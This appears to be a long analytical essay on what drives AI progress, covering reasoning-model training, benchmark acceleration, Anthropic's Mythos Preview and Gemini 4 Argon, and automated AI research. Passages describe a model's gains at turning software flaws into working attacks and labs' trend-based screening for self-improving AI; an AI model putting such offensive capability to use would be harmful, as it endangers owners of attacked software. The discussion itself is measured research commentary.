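The Transformer supports only part of Byrnes's argument. As he says, the different curves of LSTMs and Transformers show that a new design can change the relation between compute and performance. But the Transformer's advantage was smallest in small runs and grew with compute, while Byrnes needs a design with an overwhelming advantage on a single GPU. The brain may be such a design, but no machine-learning method in the MIT experiments comes close to that advantage.

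### Would a weaker version come first?

Critics of Byrnes's post return to Christiano's first premise and argue that before anyone has the full brain-like method, somebody will have a worse version that wastes a great deal of compute. A company could run that version in a large data centre, perhaps combined with a language model, and automate much of AI research more than a year before anyone can train a superintelligence on a gaming GPU. This could happen even if the method has a simple core. One could explain the core of today's language models in about thirty pages, but making them this good still took years of work.

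They also argue against him from evolution. Natural selection keeps a change only if it helps at the time, so the brain's method must have evolved from parts that were each useful without the later ones. If there are twenty such parts, researchers might find a few, get an expensive or mediocre AI, and then need years to find the rest. A counter-argument is that engineers may not copy the parts in the order in which they evolved. Someone who takes apart a modern steam engine and rebuilds it may have nothing that works until the last piece is in place, even though steam engines developed gradually.

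Byrnes answers that weak versions of the new method will exist but nobody will care about them, because language models will already do everything they can do, and do it better. His 30 person-years count only the work done after the new method overtakes language models. This reply is coherent, and it implies that better language models make his scenario more abrupt, since the new method has to be further along before anyone notices it. It also makes the theory hard to test in advance. Commenters on the original post object that his central claims rest on intuition, and that the missing ingredient may be something developers can add to a language model.

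It is also unclear how different the new design would have to be. Astral Codex Ten's *New Paradigms Won't Save You* compares AI designs to a family tree, with branches starting at neural networks in the 1950s, modern deep learning around 2010 and the Transformer in 2017. Human-level AI will very likely belong to the neural-network branch, because the brain is a neural network. If it splits off from language models only at a recent fork, companies could reuse most of their existing chips, software and skills, and would be well placed to build it first.

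In 2026 Byrnes took the MIT results as modest support for his own view. He estimates that, apart from the Transformer and the Chinchilla correction, better learning algorithms have improved efficiency by less than a factor of ten since 2018. If researchers get close to the limit of a new design that quickly, they will need little work to get from its first success to its best performance. Christiano similarly guessed in 2018 that 20 good graduate students from 1990, given modern hardware and data, could nearly match the state of the art within three years. He was defending a gradual takeoff, but the same observation fits a sudden one if the design itself comes as a surprise.

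## Reasoning models and the faster trend since 2024

The latest big change in language models was to the training that follows pretraining, while the underlying architecture was still the Transformer. In September 2024 OpenAI released o1, the first reasoning model, which writes out a long chain of reasoning before answering. Several measures of AI ability have risen faster since about then. A new method, extra compute and paid human work may all have contributed, but they arrived within months of each other, so their effects are harder to separate than in the cases of AlphaGo and AlphaFold.

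### Training on answers that a program can check

DeepSeek published a detailed account of how such training works. Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeek-R1*, describe a form of reinforcement learning that needs only questions and their correct answers. The model writes 16 answers to each question. Leaving aside a separate reward for formatting, a program gives an answer a reward r of 1 if its final result is right and 0 if it is wrong. The answer's advantage is

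A = (r − m)/s,

where m is the mean of the 16 rewards and s is their standard deviation. Training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and the others less likely. If 4 of the 16 are right, m is 0.25 and s is 0.43, so each right answer has an advantage of 1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. If all 16 are wrong, the rewards don't differ and the model learns nothing from the question.

DeepSeek trained a model called R1-Zero this way, without showing it any human examples of reasoning. Its score on AIME, an American mathematics contest for high-school students, rose from 15.6% to 77.9% in 10,400 training steps, or about 5.3 million answers. The reward did not depend on length, but the answers grew longer as the model learned to check its work and try other approaches. Words such as "wait", "mistake" and "verify" became five to seven times as common. Accuracy and length both jumped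 at step 8,200, when DeepSeek doubled the maximum length of an answer.

As in Go, a reliable test of success matters more than the details of the method. DeepSeek also tried a tree search like AlphaGo's and rewards for individual steps of reasoning, but gave up both.

### DeepSeek's replication of o1

In January 2025, four months after o1, DeepSeek released R1, a more polished model trained with the same method and some human-edited examples. R1 scored 79.8% on the 2024 AIME, against 79.2% for o1. On the 2025 contest, held after R1 was trained, R1 solved 75% of the problems and o1 solved 80%. One would expect such fast imitation if a simple idea was responsible for the gain.

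The extra training for R1 took 147,000 GPU-hours, worth about $294,000 at rental prices. R1 started from the pretrained version of DeepSeek-V3, and the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) puts the cost of training DeepSeek-V3 at $5.6 million, so the reinforcement learning added about 5%. That figure leaves out preparatory experiments on other chips, but it still shows that a company needed little additional compute to turn a good language model into a reasoning model.

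The method did need a good language model. Guo and colleagues first tried it on models with 7 billion and 16 billion parameters and saw no meaningful improvement on AIME, whereas models with 32 billion or more improved a great deal. Size may not be what matters, because a 7-billion-parameter model that specialised in mathematics did improve, reaching 22.3% against 7.9% for a version with ordinary training. That model came out before o1, so it could not have learned from o1's answers, whereas DeepSeek-V3 might have, because the web pages used to train it included text written by OpenAI's models.

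Copying an existing reasoning model worked better still. A 32-billion-parameter model scored 47.0% on AIME after its own reinforcement learning, and 72.6% when DeepSeek instead trained it on R1's answers. This method, called distillation, lets followers catch up with little compute, but DeepSeek still wanted more chips. According to *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (2025), its chief executive said that bans on chip exports, and never a lack of money, had held the company back.

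### How much of the gain is longer answers

A model has to learn to use a long answer before extra compute for answering helps much. On a set of 2024 contest problems, DeepSeek's R1 wrote an average of 8,793 tokens of reasoning and solved 61.8%. OpenAI's GPT-4o, which is not a reasoning model, wrote 711 tokens and solved 24.7%. When DeepSeek took 16 GPT-4o answers to each problem and chose the most common result, GPT-4o used more tokens than R1 but hardly improved. On AIME, choosing the most common of 64 answers raised GPT-4o's score only from 9.3% to 13.4%.

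Epoch AI's *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models* estimates that early reasoning models had a compute-equivalent gain of about 10 on mathematics and science questions, with a plausible range from 1 to 100. Reasoning training probably added less than 20% to the compute used to train them. To separate the effect of this training from that of longer answers, Epoch AI compared Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, whose extended reasoning can be switched off. It assumed that 3.7 was the same model as 3.5 with reasoning training added. In this comparison, about half the gain came from training and half from longer answers.

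This probably gives training too much credit, because 3.7 writes two or three times as much as 3.5 even with extended reasoning switched off. Comparing the two models at equal answer length shows that longer answers account for 63% to 92% of the improvement, depending on the benchmark. On difficult school mathematics, for example, training alone adds 6 percentage points and longer answers add another 28. But the model can use longer answers only because of the training, so no division of credit between the two is quite fair. The same is true of the Transformer and the compute that made it valuable.

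The division still matters for cost, because a company pays for training once but pays for long answers every time someone uses the model. *The Price of Progress* found that much recent progress on benchmarks had required more expensive models, even though the price of a given level of performance was falling five- to tenfold a year. New abilities may therefore appear first where someone will pay a lot for each answer.

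### Eight curves and four measures

Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (April 2026) tested whether progress had sped up. It used four measures: the ECI, the logarithm of METR's 50% time horizon, an index of mathematics benchmarks, and an index based on WeirdML, a set of machine-learning programming tasks. The researchers fitted eight curves of score against time to each measure.

| Curve | Form | Kind of progress |
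|---|---|---|
| Single line | y = a + bt | Constant pace |
| Separate lines | One line for reasoning models and one for the others | A possible jump and a new pace |
| Line with an optional break | Up to one change of slope, at a date chosen from the data | A change of pace |
| Line with a logarithmic term | y = a + t(b + c ln t) | Very gradual acceleration |
| Quadratic | y = a + bt + ct² | Steady acceleration |
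| Power law | y = a + b(t + t₀)^p, with p > 1 | Acceleration that depends on p |
| Exponential | y = a + be^(ct) | A pace that itself grows exponentially |
| Hyperbola | y = a + b/(t₀ − t) | Infinite progress by a finite date |

A flexible curve can fit past data well just by following the noise. To guard against this, the researchers fitted each curve to only the early results, measured how badly it predicted later ones, then added another result and repeated the process. They decided beforehand to judge the curves mainly on predictions up to six months ahead.

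Three of the measures showed strong evidence of acceleration, and separate lines for reasoning models and other models predicted them best overall. Reasoning models started with a one-off jump and then improved two to three times as fast. But several of the accelerating curves did almost as well on individual measures, so the results don't show whether the new pace is constant or still increasing. The researchers also decided to try separate lines only after reasoning models had appeared, and testing on later data can't fully remove the advantage of hindsight.

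Some people expect time horizons to keep accelerating. Todd gives their argument in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, which is that an AI with the planning and error-correction skills for a task that takes several weeks should also be able to handle one that takes several months. A reader objected that junior programmers who can finish a task of several weeks are still not ready to lead a large project. This is a good objection, and the results so far can't settle the matter.

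An earlier analysis, Epoch AI's *Frontier AI capabilities accelerated*, dated the acceleration on the ECI to April 2024, when progress went from about 8 points a year to about 15. Growth in METR's time horizon sped up by 40% in October 2024. The April date is five months before o1, so reasoning models may not fully explain the acceleration, though there are too few models to date it precisely. If the ECI figures are right, the best models in September 2026 were about 17 points above the old trend, or two years of progress at the earlier rate. A lasting increase in pace can thus put AI further ahead of the old trend than most single jumps would.

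A single straight line gave the best predictions on WeirdML, where models get only five attempts to submit working code and can't use outside tools. Companies haven't recently trained models for this kind of work, which suggests the acceleration is limited to skills that companies have targeted. However, the index covers only about a year before reasoning models, so a change in the trend might not show up.

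### A new method, more compute and paid work

Growth in total training compute can't be the main cause of the faster trend. Epoch AI reports that GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5 because OpenAI focused on a smaller model and its post-training, the stage that includes reinforcement learning. This counts against the simplest scaling account, in which capability depends only on total training compute.

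Compute for reinforcement learning grew quickly. OpenAI used ten times as much of it for o3 as for o1, and Redwood Research guessed in 2025 that OpenAI could increase the amount another thirtyfold with the compute it already had. But each further tenfold increase requires a larger rise in total training compute. If reinforcement learning starts at 5% of the compute used for pretraining, the first tenfold increase raises the combined total by only 43%, while the second multiplies it by four. The early growth was therefore possible because reinforcement learning had been using little of the available compute, and the pace may drop when it uses most of it.

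Companies also needed suitable training tasks, and Redwood Research thought the supply of these tasks limited reinforcement learning more than compute did. DeepSeek trained R1 on about 80,000 questions in mathematics, programming, science and logic, many of them from existing contests. It did much less training on practical software engineering, because testing each attempt took too long. R1 scored 41 percentage points higher than DeepSeek-V3 on AIME, but only 7 points higher on SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real software problems. Both models had the same pretraining, so the training method alone was not enough, and developers also needed tasks that could be marked quickly and reliably.

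Like other training data, these tasks don't fit neatly under either compute or algorithms. A few ideas for generating them automatically would count as algorithmic progress, but paying thousands of people to write them is more like buying compute, since a company can get more by spending more. Redwood Research didn't know whether automatic generation or human labour mattered more for models like o3, but expected progress to slow if it depended mainly on human labour.

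Epoch AI points out that reinforcement learning, longer reasoning and more compute for answering all became common within a few months, so its curves can't separate their effects. Most plausibly, the new method produced the initial jump and made it worth spending much more on compute and training tasks, which then kept progress fast. If so, the scaling and engineering accounts are both partly right, though neither would have predicted the timing.

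### Ten thousand agents on one problem

By 2026 the trend had reached research mathematics. DeepSeek left proofs out of R1's training because it was hard to determine whether they were correct. Software such as Lean can now check any proof that someone has translated into its formal language. On 8 September 2026 OpenAI published an AI proof, with a Lean version, that solves the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the seven Millennium Prize problems. It shows that the equations of fluid flow can produce unlimited speeds in a finite time, even if the fluid starts at rest and the outside force on it is smooth.

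According to *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026), OpenAI staff heard a rumour on 1 September that two Millennium problems had been solved, and set an unreleased model to work on all the open ones. They gave different versions of each problem to different groups of AI agents, which could run code and send messages within their group. Nearly 100 agents solved a related problem, about fluids without viscosity, in about 50 hours. The staff then moved agents from the other Millennium problems to Navier–Stokes, showed them that solution, and later passed the most useful findings from each group to the others. The successful group had about 10,000 agents and found the proof 88 hours after the first agents started.

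Those agents wrote about 130 billion tokens, nearly 15 million times as many as R1 used on an average contest problem. Each agent averaged 13 million tokens and 270 messages. Even so, Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI put the computing cost at several million dollars, according to Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math’s $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems*. Many organisations could afford that, but only OpenAI had the model, which was significantly more capable than its best public one.

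The organisation of the agents probably helped, since the staff concentrated them on the most promising problem and shared useful results between groups. But OpenAI reports no comparison with 10,000 agents working separately, or with one group that never saw the earlier solution. Without one, nobody can tell how much of the success came from cooperation and how much from a better model making more attempts.

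The AI systems also had human ideas to build on. Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa had developed a way to build a singularity, the point where speeds become infinite, by combining an endless series of well-behaved flows. Their construction used an outside force that was not smooth enough to meet the prize conditions, and the AI systems overcame that obstacle. Tristan Buckmaster, a mathematician at New York University, and Levent Alpöge of Anthropic had used AI models to build on the same work, and by 22 August had a Lean-checked proof for fluids without viscosity under an outside force. OpenAI says that it did not see their work, but Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026) reports that the company could not entirely rule out an indirect benefit from data on their use of its products. Since two teams got so close within weeks, the wider progress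 in AI and mathematics seems to have mattered more than how any one team organised its agents. The rumour mainly affected when OpenAI attempted the problem.

### One model with two scores

The ARC-AGI-3 benchmark makes it easier to separate a model's contribution from that of the software around it. Its puzzle games come without stated rules or goals, so the player has to work out both. When it appeared in March 2026, people could solve every game, while the best AI models scored under 1%.

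ARC Prize, the organisation behind the benchmark, reports results from two setups. Its standard setup is the same for every company's models and lets a model keep only the notes it writes. The adapted setup uses the developer's own tools, which preserve the model's earlier reasoning between moves and condense long histories. The table also includes tests that OpenAI and the software project Strands Agents ran with their own setups.

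| Model | Standard setup | Adapted setup |
|---|---|---|
| Best models in March 2026 | Under 1% | – |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, July 2026 | 7.8% | About triple the standard result, in OpenAI's test |
| Claude Opus 5 | 30.16% | 99.95%, in Strands Agents' test |
| GPT-6 Astra, September 2026 | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra, November 2026 | 70.3% | 100% |

The first column is the better guide to the models' progress because the setup stays the same. GPT-6 Astra scored 55 points higher than OpenAI's earlier model, a gain made in about two months. It beat Opus 5 by less than 33 points, so part of that gain was catching up. Companies may also have trained later models on similar games once they had seen the benchmark.

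The differences between columns come from the setup used to run the models. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, the standard setup discarded GPT-5.6 Sol's reasoning after each action, so the model had to keep working out the same game. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) attributes the improvement to keeping that reasoning and condensing the history. GPT-6 Astra's higher score did not come from more compute, since ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* lists a cost of $26,000 for the 62.7% score and $19,000 for the 99.9% one.

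Strands Agents' *Our production SDK hit 99.95% on ARC-AGI-3* promotes the project's own software, so its result is weaker evidence than ARC Prize's. But if the result is right, the older Opus 5 with good software did better than GPT-6.2 Astra on the standard setup. Anyone who adopted that software would have gained almost 70 points without a new model. Abilities can go unused because nobody has built the right tools for them, which is another kind of overhang.

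Small teams can still make large gains on such a well-defined problem. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Tufa Labs won the separate ARC-AGI-3 competition with 72.56%, using an open-source system that runs without an internet connection. In the competition for the older ARC-AGI-2, the winning score rose from 24.03% to 91.25% in a year. These results show that when a task has a clear score, skilled work on the system can raise that score as much as a new generation of models can. But the entrants built their systems for one type of puzzle, while GPT-6.2 Astra is a general model, so the results don't show that a small team could match OpenAI on other tasks.

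## Claude Mythos Preview and Gemini 4 Argon, two models above trend

When a language model scores above trend, outsiders usually have to guess how much compute and which methods went into it. In 2026 two companies that had this information published explanations for their own models. On 7 April Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, which was so good at attacking software that the company gave it only to selected partners. In October Google DeepMind reported on Gemini 4 Argon. Both companies mainly wanted to know whether AI had begun to speed up AI research, which they treat as a warning sign. They said less about how much compute, ideas and engineering each contributed.

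### How Anthropic measured the bend

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), the safety and capability report on Mythos Preview, introduces the AECI, an internal version of Epoch AI's Epoch Capabilities Index. The AECI uses the same statistical method. Its data cover about 300 models, mostly from Epoch AI's public data, and hundreds of benchmarks, mostly Anthropic's own. Few models have been scored on both the internal and the public benchmarks, so the two sets of results are only loosely connected, and AECI scores aren't comparable with public ones.

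Anthropic drew the trend using the best-scoring configuration of each of its models, and kept only the models that beat all earlier ones. This left eight models up to Claude Opus 4.6, released on 5 February. The company then split the series at a chosen model, fitted a straight line to each side and divided the later slope by the earlier one. A ratio of 2 would mean the speed of progress had doubled.

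The result depends heavily on where the split falls. With a split at Claude Opus 4.5, the slope rises from 15.5 points a year to 28.8, a ratio of 1.86. With a split at Opus 4.6, it rises from 15.7 to 67.4, a ratio of about 4.3. The later slope in the second case is based on only two models, Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview, which are two months apart.

A slope over such a short period depends as much on release dates as on capability. Anthropic's later system card for Claude Opus 4.7 puts Mythos Preview 5.8 points above a line that rises 13.6 points a year. The line would have risen 2.3 points in the two months after Opus 4.6, so Mythos Preview gained about 8 points on Opus 4.6. That is a rate of 48 points a year, or 3.6 times the slope of the line. If Anthropic had announced the same model two months later, the ratio would have been 1.8. Dating the model to 24 February, when staff began to use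 an early version widely, would give a ratio above 11.

The distance above the trend line is a steadier measure. It would be 7.4 points with the February date and 3.5 with a June date, so Mythos Preview was between 3 and 6.5 months ahead of Anthropic's own trend. The April date gives a lead of 5 months. The earlier system card implies a larger lead of over 6 months, because 4.3 times the usual pace means more than 8 months of progress in 2 months. Anthropic's two fits of the same trend therefore differ by more than a month, even with the same announcement date.

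### Few benchmarks hard enough

Most of the benchmarks behind the AECI are below Mythos Preview's level, so Anthropic gives wide error bars for the model. It calculated them by refitting the index 100 times, each time on a random 80% of the benchmarks.

That procedure shows how much the score depends on which benchmarks happen to be in the pool. It can't detect a bias in the pool as a whole, and Anthropic calls the choice of benchmarks its greatest uncertainty. A different, equally reasonable selection could give more or less weight to the model's strengths. The company used benchmarks it regularly tracks, which at least stopped it from choosing new ones to suit the result. But a developer tends to track the skills it is trying to improve, so an internal index may rise faster than a neutral one.

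Anthropic also refitted the index without certain families of benchmarks and certain groups of models. For each earlier release, it repeated the analysis using only the data available on that date. This is a useful check because a new model's score rests on a few hard tests, so every model might have looked like a break in the trend when it first appeared. Anthropic first describes the slope ratio as relatively stable under these tests, but concludes a few pages later that the size of the bend varied significantly with the data and the method. The second description fits the range from 1.86 to 4.3 better. It is fairly certain that Mythos Preview was above the line, but not by how much.

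METR's time horizon reveals little about the size of the gain. If five AECI points correspond to one doubling of the horizon, as five points did on the public index at its launch, a gain of 8 points would raise Opus 4.6's horizon from 12 hours to about 37, far beyond what METR's tasks can measure reliably.

### Gains on research tasks and in hacking

Anthropic's older tests of AI research skills give a rough idea of how broad the improvement was. These tests either have no maximum score or have one that models had not yet reached, so they can still show differences between strong models.

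| Task | Opus 4.5 | Opus 4.6 | Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|---|
| Making a low-level program run faster, best speed-up | 252× | 190× | 399× |
| Making the training of a language model faster, average speed-up | 17× | 34× | 52× |
| Forecasting a time series, error (lower is better) | 5.71 | 5.80 | 4.55 |
| Training a simulated four-legged robot, best score | 19.5 | 21.0 | 30.9 |
| Writing a compiler, share of complex tests passed | 69% | 66% | 77% |
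| Internal suite of research tasks | 0.604 | 0.612 | 0.650 |

Opus 4.6 did worse than its predecessor on three of the six, while Mythos Preview beat both models on all six. A quirk in one benchmark is therefore unlikely to explain the whole jump. However, the tasks are all in programming and machine learning, so the results are little evidence of progress in other skills.

The first row also shows how much the surrounding software and the unit of measurement can matter. Opus 4.6 reached a speed-up of 427× with an experimental set of tools, which is higher than Mythos Preview's result with the standard set. With the standard tools, Mythos Preview's speed-up was only about twice Opus 4.6's, but the gap is larger in hours of expert work. Anthropic equates 200× with eight hours and 300× with forty, so Opus 4.6 falls just short of eight hours while Mythos Preview passes forty.

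Claude Mythos Preview's release was restricted because of its gain in hacking ability. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) reviewed the public evidence and found that the model was about seven months ahead of trend at turning known software flaws into working attacks. It was unclear how much better the model was in practice at finding flaws.

Anthropic's tests show a similar difference. In CyberGym, a model gets a rough description of a known weakness in real software and has to reproduce it. Mythos Preview had a success rate of 83%, compared with 67% for Opus 4.6. In an earlier project on Firefox, Opus 4.6 produced working attacks only twice in several hundred attempts. Anthropic later turned that project into a formal test, with some of the browser's defences removed, and Mythos Preview succeeded reliably. It could use four different bugs to run its own code, while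 Opus 4.6 could use only one, and did so inconsistently.

Exploiting a software flaw also takes several steps, and failing at any one ruins the attempt. The model has to choose a promising crash, gain some control over the program's memory and then build the full attack. Moderate improvement at each step probably accounts for part of the apparent leap in hacking, and would explain why the overall index moved less. The leap still mattered to people responsible for the software under attack. Outside testers reported that Mythos Preview was the first model to complete a simulated attack on a corporate network that would take an expert more than ten hours.

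### Human research, on the word of staff

Anthropic uses the AECI trend to screen for AI that speeds up AI research. Its safety policy sets a threshold at roughly two years of progress in one year, if AI is responsible for the speedup. A bend in the trend shows only that further investigation is needed, since more staff, better tools or more compute could also cause it.

Anthropic attributes the gains it could identify to "human research, not AI assistance". It bases this on interviews with the people involved, who said they had made the advances without significant help from the AI models of the time. Anthropic calls the interviews its most direct evidence, but also the evidence it is least able to support in public, because the research details are sensitive. It gave some outside reviewers more information.

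The researchers who made an advance are well placed to say how they made it, but readers can't tell how many advances there were, whether they concerned pretraining or later stages, or how many of the 5.8 points they explain. The wording "gains we can identify" also means that some gains may have no identified cause. Anthropic had an interest in the answer, because an AI-driven doubling of progress would have crossed its own threshold. In its favour, the company admitted that it was less confident in its conclusion than it had been for any earlier model.

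Whatever sped up the work on Mythos Preview happened before the model was finished, so any AI that helped must have been an earlier and weaker one. The bend therefore doesn't measure how useful Mythos Preview itself is to researchers. Any speedup from it would appear in the scores of models that Anthropic built with its help. An index of this kind would therefore detect self-improving AI at least one model after the feedback had begun.

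Anthropic's remaining arguments are about the use of Mythos Preview, so they are only indirect evidence about who or what built it. Staff reported large productivity gains from using the model, but the company estimates that it has less than doubled the overall pace of progress. Some employees also claimed in the first weeks that the model had made major research contributions on its own. Colleagues who looked into these claims found that each contribution was real but smaller than it had seemed, or different in kind. In some cases the model had reliably carried out an approach that a person had specified. If the strongest model was not doubling the pace of research, its weaker predecessors probably weren't either.

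So AI assistance is unlikely to have been the main cause. But we still know little about how much compute contributed, because "human research" could mean a new learning algorithm, months of work on data, or the engineering that let the company train a much larger model than before.

### What a lead of five months requires

The trend line rises 13.6 points a year, so 5.8 points above it equals 5.8/13.6 of a year's progress. If effective compute grows 13.5-fold a year, as in the earlier conversion, that corresponds to 13.5^(5.8/13.6), or about 3 times the effective compute expected in April 2026. Other published growth rates give 2.7 to 5 times.

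Anthropic could have reached Claude Mythos Preview's above-trend result with ordinary methods and a training run three times the expected size, which the compute trend would have reached about nine months later. Better methods alone could have been enough if they improved efficiency by as much as it normally improves in about a year. A run 1.7 times the expected size would also have been enough if the methods were 1.7 times as efficient as expected. None of these requires anything like the hundredfold increase in compute between GPT-2 and GPT-3, or a new design on the scale of the Transformer.

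### A larger model

Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at Redwood Research, guessed that Anthropic used about 10²⁷ FLOP to train Mythos Preview and thought that its pretraining might have been scaled up or improved. Epoch AI's long-run trend for the largest training runs predicts roughly that amount for early 2026, so a run of that size would be normal for the industry. But the AECI trend tracks Anthropic's models, so the run should be compared with the size expected from Anthropic. If the company's earlier models used less compute than the largest in the industry, 10²⁷ FLOP would still be a big step up for it.

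Some signs point to such a step. Leaked information placed Mythos Preview in a new tier of models called Capybara, larger and more capable than the Opus tier. Anthropic also charged more for it than for Opus, and larger models cost more to run. But price is weak evidence of size, because a company can also charge more when a model has no close rival or when chips are short. It is even weaker evidence of training compute, because a developer can train a smaller model for longer. Greenblatt's figure is also a guess, and an error of a factor of three would change the answer.

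When a company that sells small, medium and large models adds a still larger size, its best score should jump once and then improve at about the same rate as before. The large models that used to set its records should stay on the old trend line. A new method that worked equally well at every size would also raise the smaller models' scores, once the company had trained them with it.

### Catching up, or favourable benchmarks

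The technology writer Ramez Naam proposed that Anthropic had been catching up with the frontier. He converted Anthropic's scores to the public scale with help from a Claude Opus model, and Mythos Preview looked less impressive on that scale. The conversion has at least one error, since its score for Claude 3 Opus doesn't match the public one, though most of the other scores do.

Greenblatt challenged Naam's reading that Anthropic was catching up. The time-horizon results also make that reading hard to accept for software, where Anthropic already had the leading model, Opus 4.6, in March. Anthropic could still have been behind in other skills, such as mathematics or understanding images, and improvement in those skills would then appear on a general index as a jump for Anthropic but not for the field. Catching up could therefore explain part of the AECI gain, but it doesn't explain Mythos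 Preview's lead in hacking and programming, which attracted the most attention.

Naam's conversion also raises the question of whether public benchmarks would show the same jump as the internal ones. If they show a smaller jump, Anthropic may have been training for the skills its own tests measure. This could happen without any attempt to inflate the index, because a company that sells coding tools will build coding tests, use them to decide which training methods to keep, and end up with models that do especially well on them. The broad gains on research tasks don't rule this out, since Anthropic wrote or chose those tasks too.

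### Opus 4.7 and the months that followed

Anthropic announced Opus 4.7 nine days after Mythos Preview. The Opus 4.7 system card puts the model 1.0 point above the earlier trend line, which is less than a month of progress and within the margin of error. Opus 4.7 was about 4.5 points weaker than Mythos Preview.

The most informative public evidence about why Mythos Preview was above trend is that Opus 4.7 was not well above the line. It should have been if Anthropic had found a method that saved two thirds of the compute at any size and had used it in both models. This fits the explanation that Mythos Preview was a larger model. It also fits a method that helps mainly at large scale, as the Transformer did, in which case the research advance and the larger run were both necessary.

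A less interesting possibility is that Anthropic started work on Opus 4.7 before the new methods were ready, or built it on an older pretrained model. Anthropic may also have trained Opus 4.7 partly on Mythos Preview's answers. Without this help, Opus 4.7 might have fallen below the line, so its position would be weak evidence about the methods used to train it. On balance, the most likely explanation seems to be a larger model, together with some research that made it work. Public information isn't enough to work out how much each contributed.

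Opus 4.7 provides almost no evidence about whether Mythos Preview has sped up Anthropic's research. Staff had been using an early version of Mythos Preview for only seven weeks, far too short a time to plan, train and test a new model with its help.

It also has no direct effect on Anthropic's slope ratio, because the company leaves out models that don't set a record. The ratio therefore can't show a return to the old line until another model beats Mythos Preview. The old line would not reach Mythos Preview's score until about mid-September, so for five months any model that set a new record had to be above that line.

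One description places Claude Mythos 5, which Anthropic released in June, on trend. If Mythos 5 was at least as capable as Mythos Preview, it can't have been on the old trend line, which Mythos Preview was already above. It was presumably on a new line that starts from Mythos Preview's level and rises at about the usual rate. That would be a one-off jump followed by normal progress, as one would expect from a new size of model.

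Epoch AI's public index suggests that the steepest of Anthropic's slopes did not continue. The frontier there rose from GPT-5's 150 points in August 2025 to GPT-6 Astra's 166 in September 2026, or about 15 points a year, almost exactly the pace since 2024. At that slope, 67 points a year, it would have gained 28 points between April and September. The two indexes use different scales, but they had been rising at similar rates, so scale can't explain so large a gap. A slope ratio of 1.86 is harder to rule out over such a short period, especially if companies keep their strongest models off public leaderboards.

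Anyone who extended the line from Opus 4.6 through Mythos Preview would have forecast explosive progress by the end of the year. People who treated Mythos Preview as an outlier made more accurate forecasts. Its lead was only five months, but that mattered in practice because the ordinary trend was already so fast.

### Gemini 4 Argon

Google had been behind for much of 2026. According to Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), Argon was the company's first proprietary model in over seven months larger than its small, cheap Flash models. Artificial Analysis, a firm that tests AI models, combines benchmarks into its Intelligence Index, on which the models scored as follows.

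| Model | Score |
|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, Google's previous large model | 30 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 41 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 52 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 53 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 53 |

Argon was 23 points better than Google's last large model, 12 points better than the best model of any size that Google had on sale, and no better than the best model from any company. Google closed the gap in one step because it had gone seven months without releasing a large model. If it had released another one halfway through, the same progress would probably have looked like two ordinary steps.

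Argon also used more compute for each answer than its closest rival, GPT-6 Astra. It wrote an average of 62,000 tokens per task, while Astra wrote 27,000. An introductory discount made Argon cheaper to use, but at its standard price it costs about a fifth more per task than Astra. Google matched OpenAI's score but used more tokens to do it, so some of Argon's result must come from longer answers.

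Google DeepMind's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) assesses the risks from AI that does machine-learning research. It finds "no significant end-to-end acceleration" of AI research and development, though AI now automates some parts of the work while people remain involved. Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet...* (2026) adds that about 88% of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute, even though AI wrote most of the company's production code, and that DeepMind's internal index of capability had risen at a steady rate. Argon scored above the trend on that index, and DeepMind credited this to more compute and to organisational investment.

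The trend can be steady even if one model is above it, because one high point doesn't change the slope of a long line. It is less clear that a steady trend means AI isn't speeding up research. If each improvement is harder to find than the last, as many economists expect of research, AI could be making researchers much faster while the index keeps rising at its old rate. The 88% figure helps here because it describes how the work is done. But it counts any change that a person had to steer, even though steering may take only a minute when writing the code used to take a day.

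DeepMind attributes Argon's score to compute and organisational investment, which gives some support to both of the main accounts of AI progress. Compute fits the scaling account, while organisational investment is a sociological factor, though the phrase could cover new staff, merged teams or simply higher priority. The two are hard to separate at Google, which designs its own processors and owns huge data centres, so giving one model more compute depends largely on managers taking it from something else. The result shows how quickly a rich company can recover once it decides to, but it is less useful as evidence of how far any company can pull ahead.

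Two months after Argon's benchmark results were announced, DeepMind's own account seemed to shift. The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026) reports an interview published on 29 November in which Koray Kavukcuoglu, who runs the laboratory, called recursive self-improvement a major factor in its recent gains. By this he meant AI that helps scientists design, train and debug its successors.

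The two statements can both be true. AI can be a major factor in the work, helping with almost every stage, without making the whole process much faster. DeepMind may also have changed its tools between the report and the interview. Kavukcuoglu's remark was partly about more frequent releases, and a company can release models more often while each one improves less on the last. Where the two statements conflict, the October report deserves more weight, because DeepMind based it on a measured trend and wrote it for readers who wanted to know about risks, while an executive in an interview has more reason to make the work sound impressive.

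## AI that does AI research

AI that can do AI research would test the two accounts more directly than any past case. Suppose a company can run a million copies of a model as good as its best researchers, but has no more chips than before. Progress should speed up enormously if skilled work sets its pace, but only a little if computing power does, because the copies would spend most of their time waiting for experiments to finish.

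Automating AI research would probably add a lot of labour. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) estimates that the chips used to train a leading model can afterwards run hundreds of thousands of copies of it, rising to millions within a few years. Each copy might do far less than a person. If a copy needs thousands of seconds of reasoning to match one second of an expert's thought, ten million copies do the work of only a few thousand people. But *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* estimates that AI's total cognitive labour is growing more than 500 times as fast as humanity's, so AI's contribution could soon be large even if it starts small.

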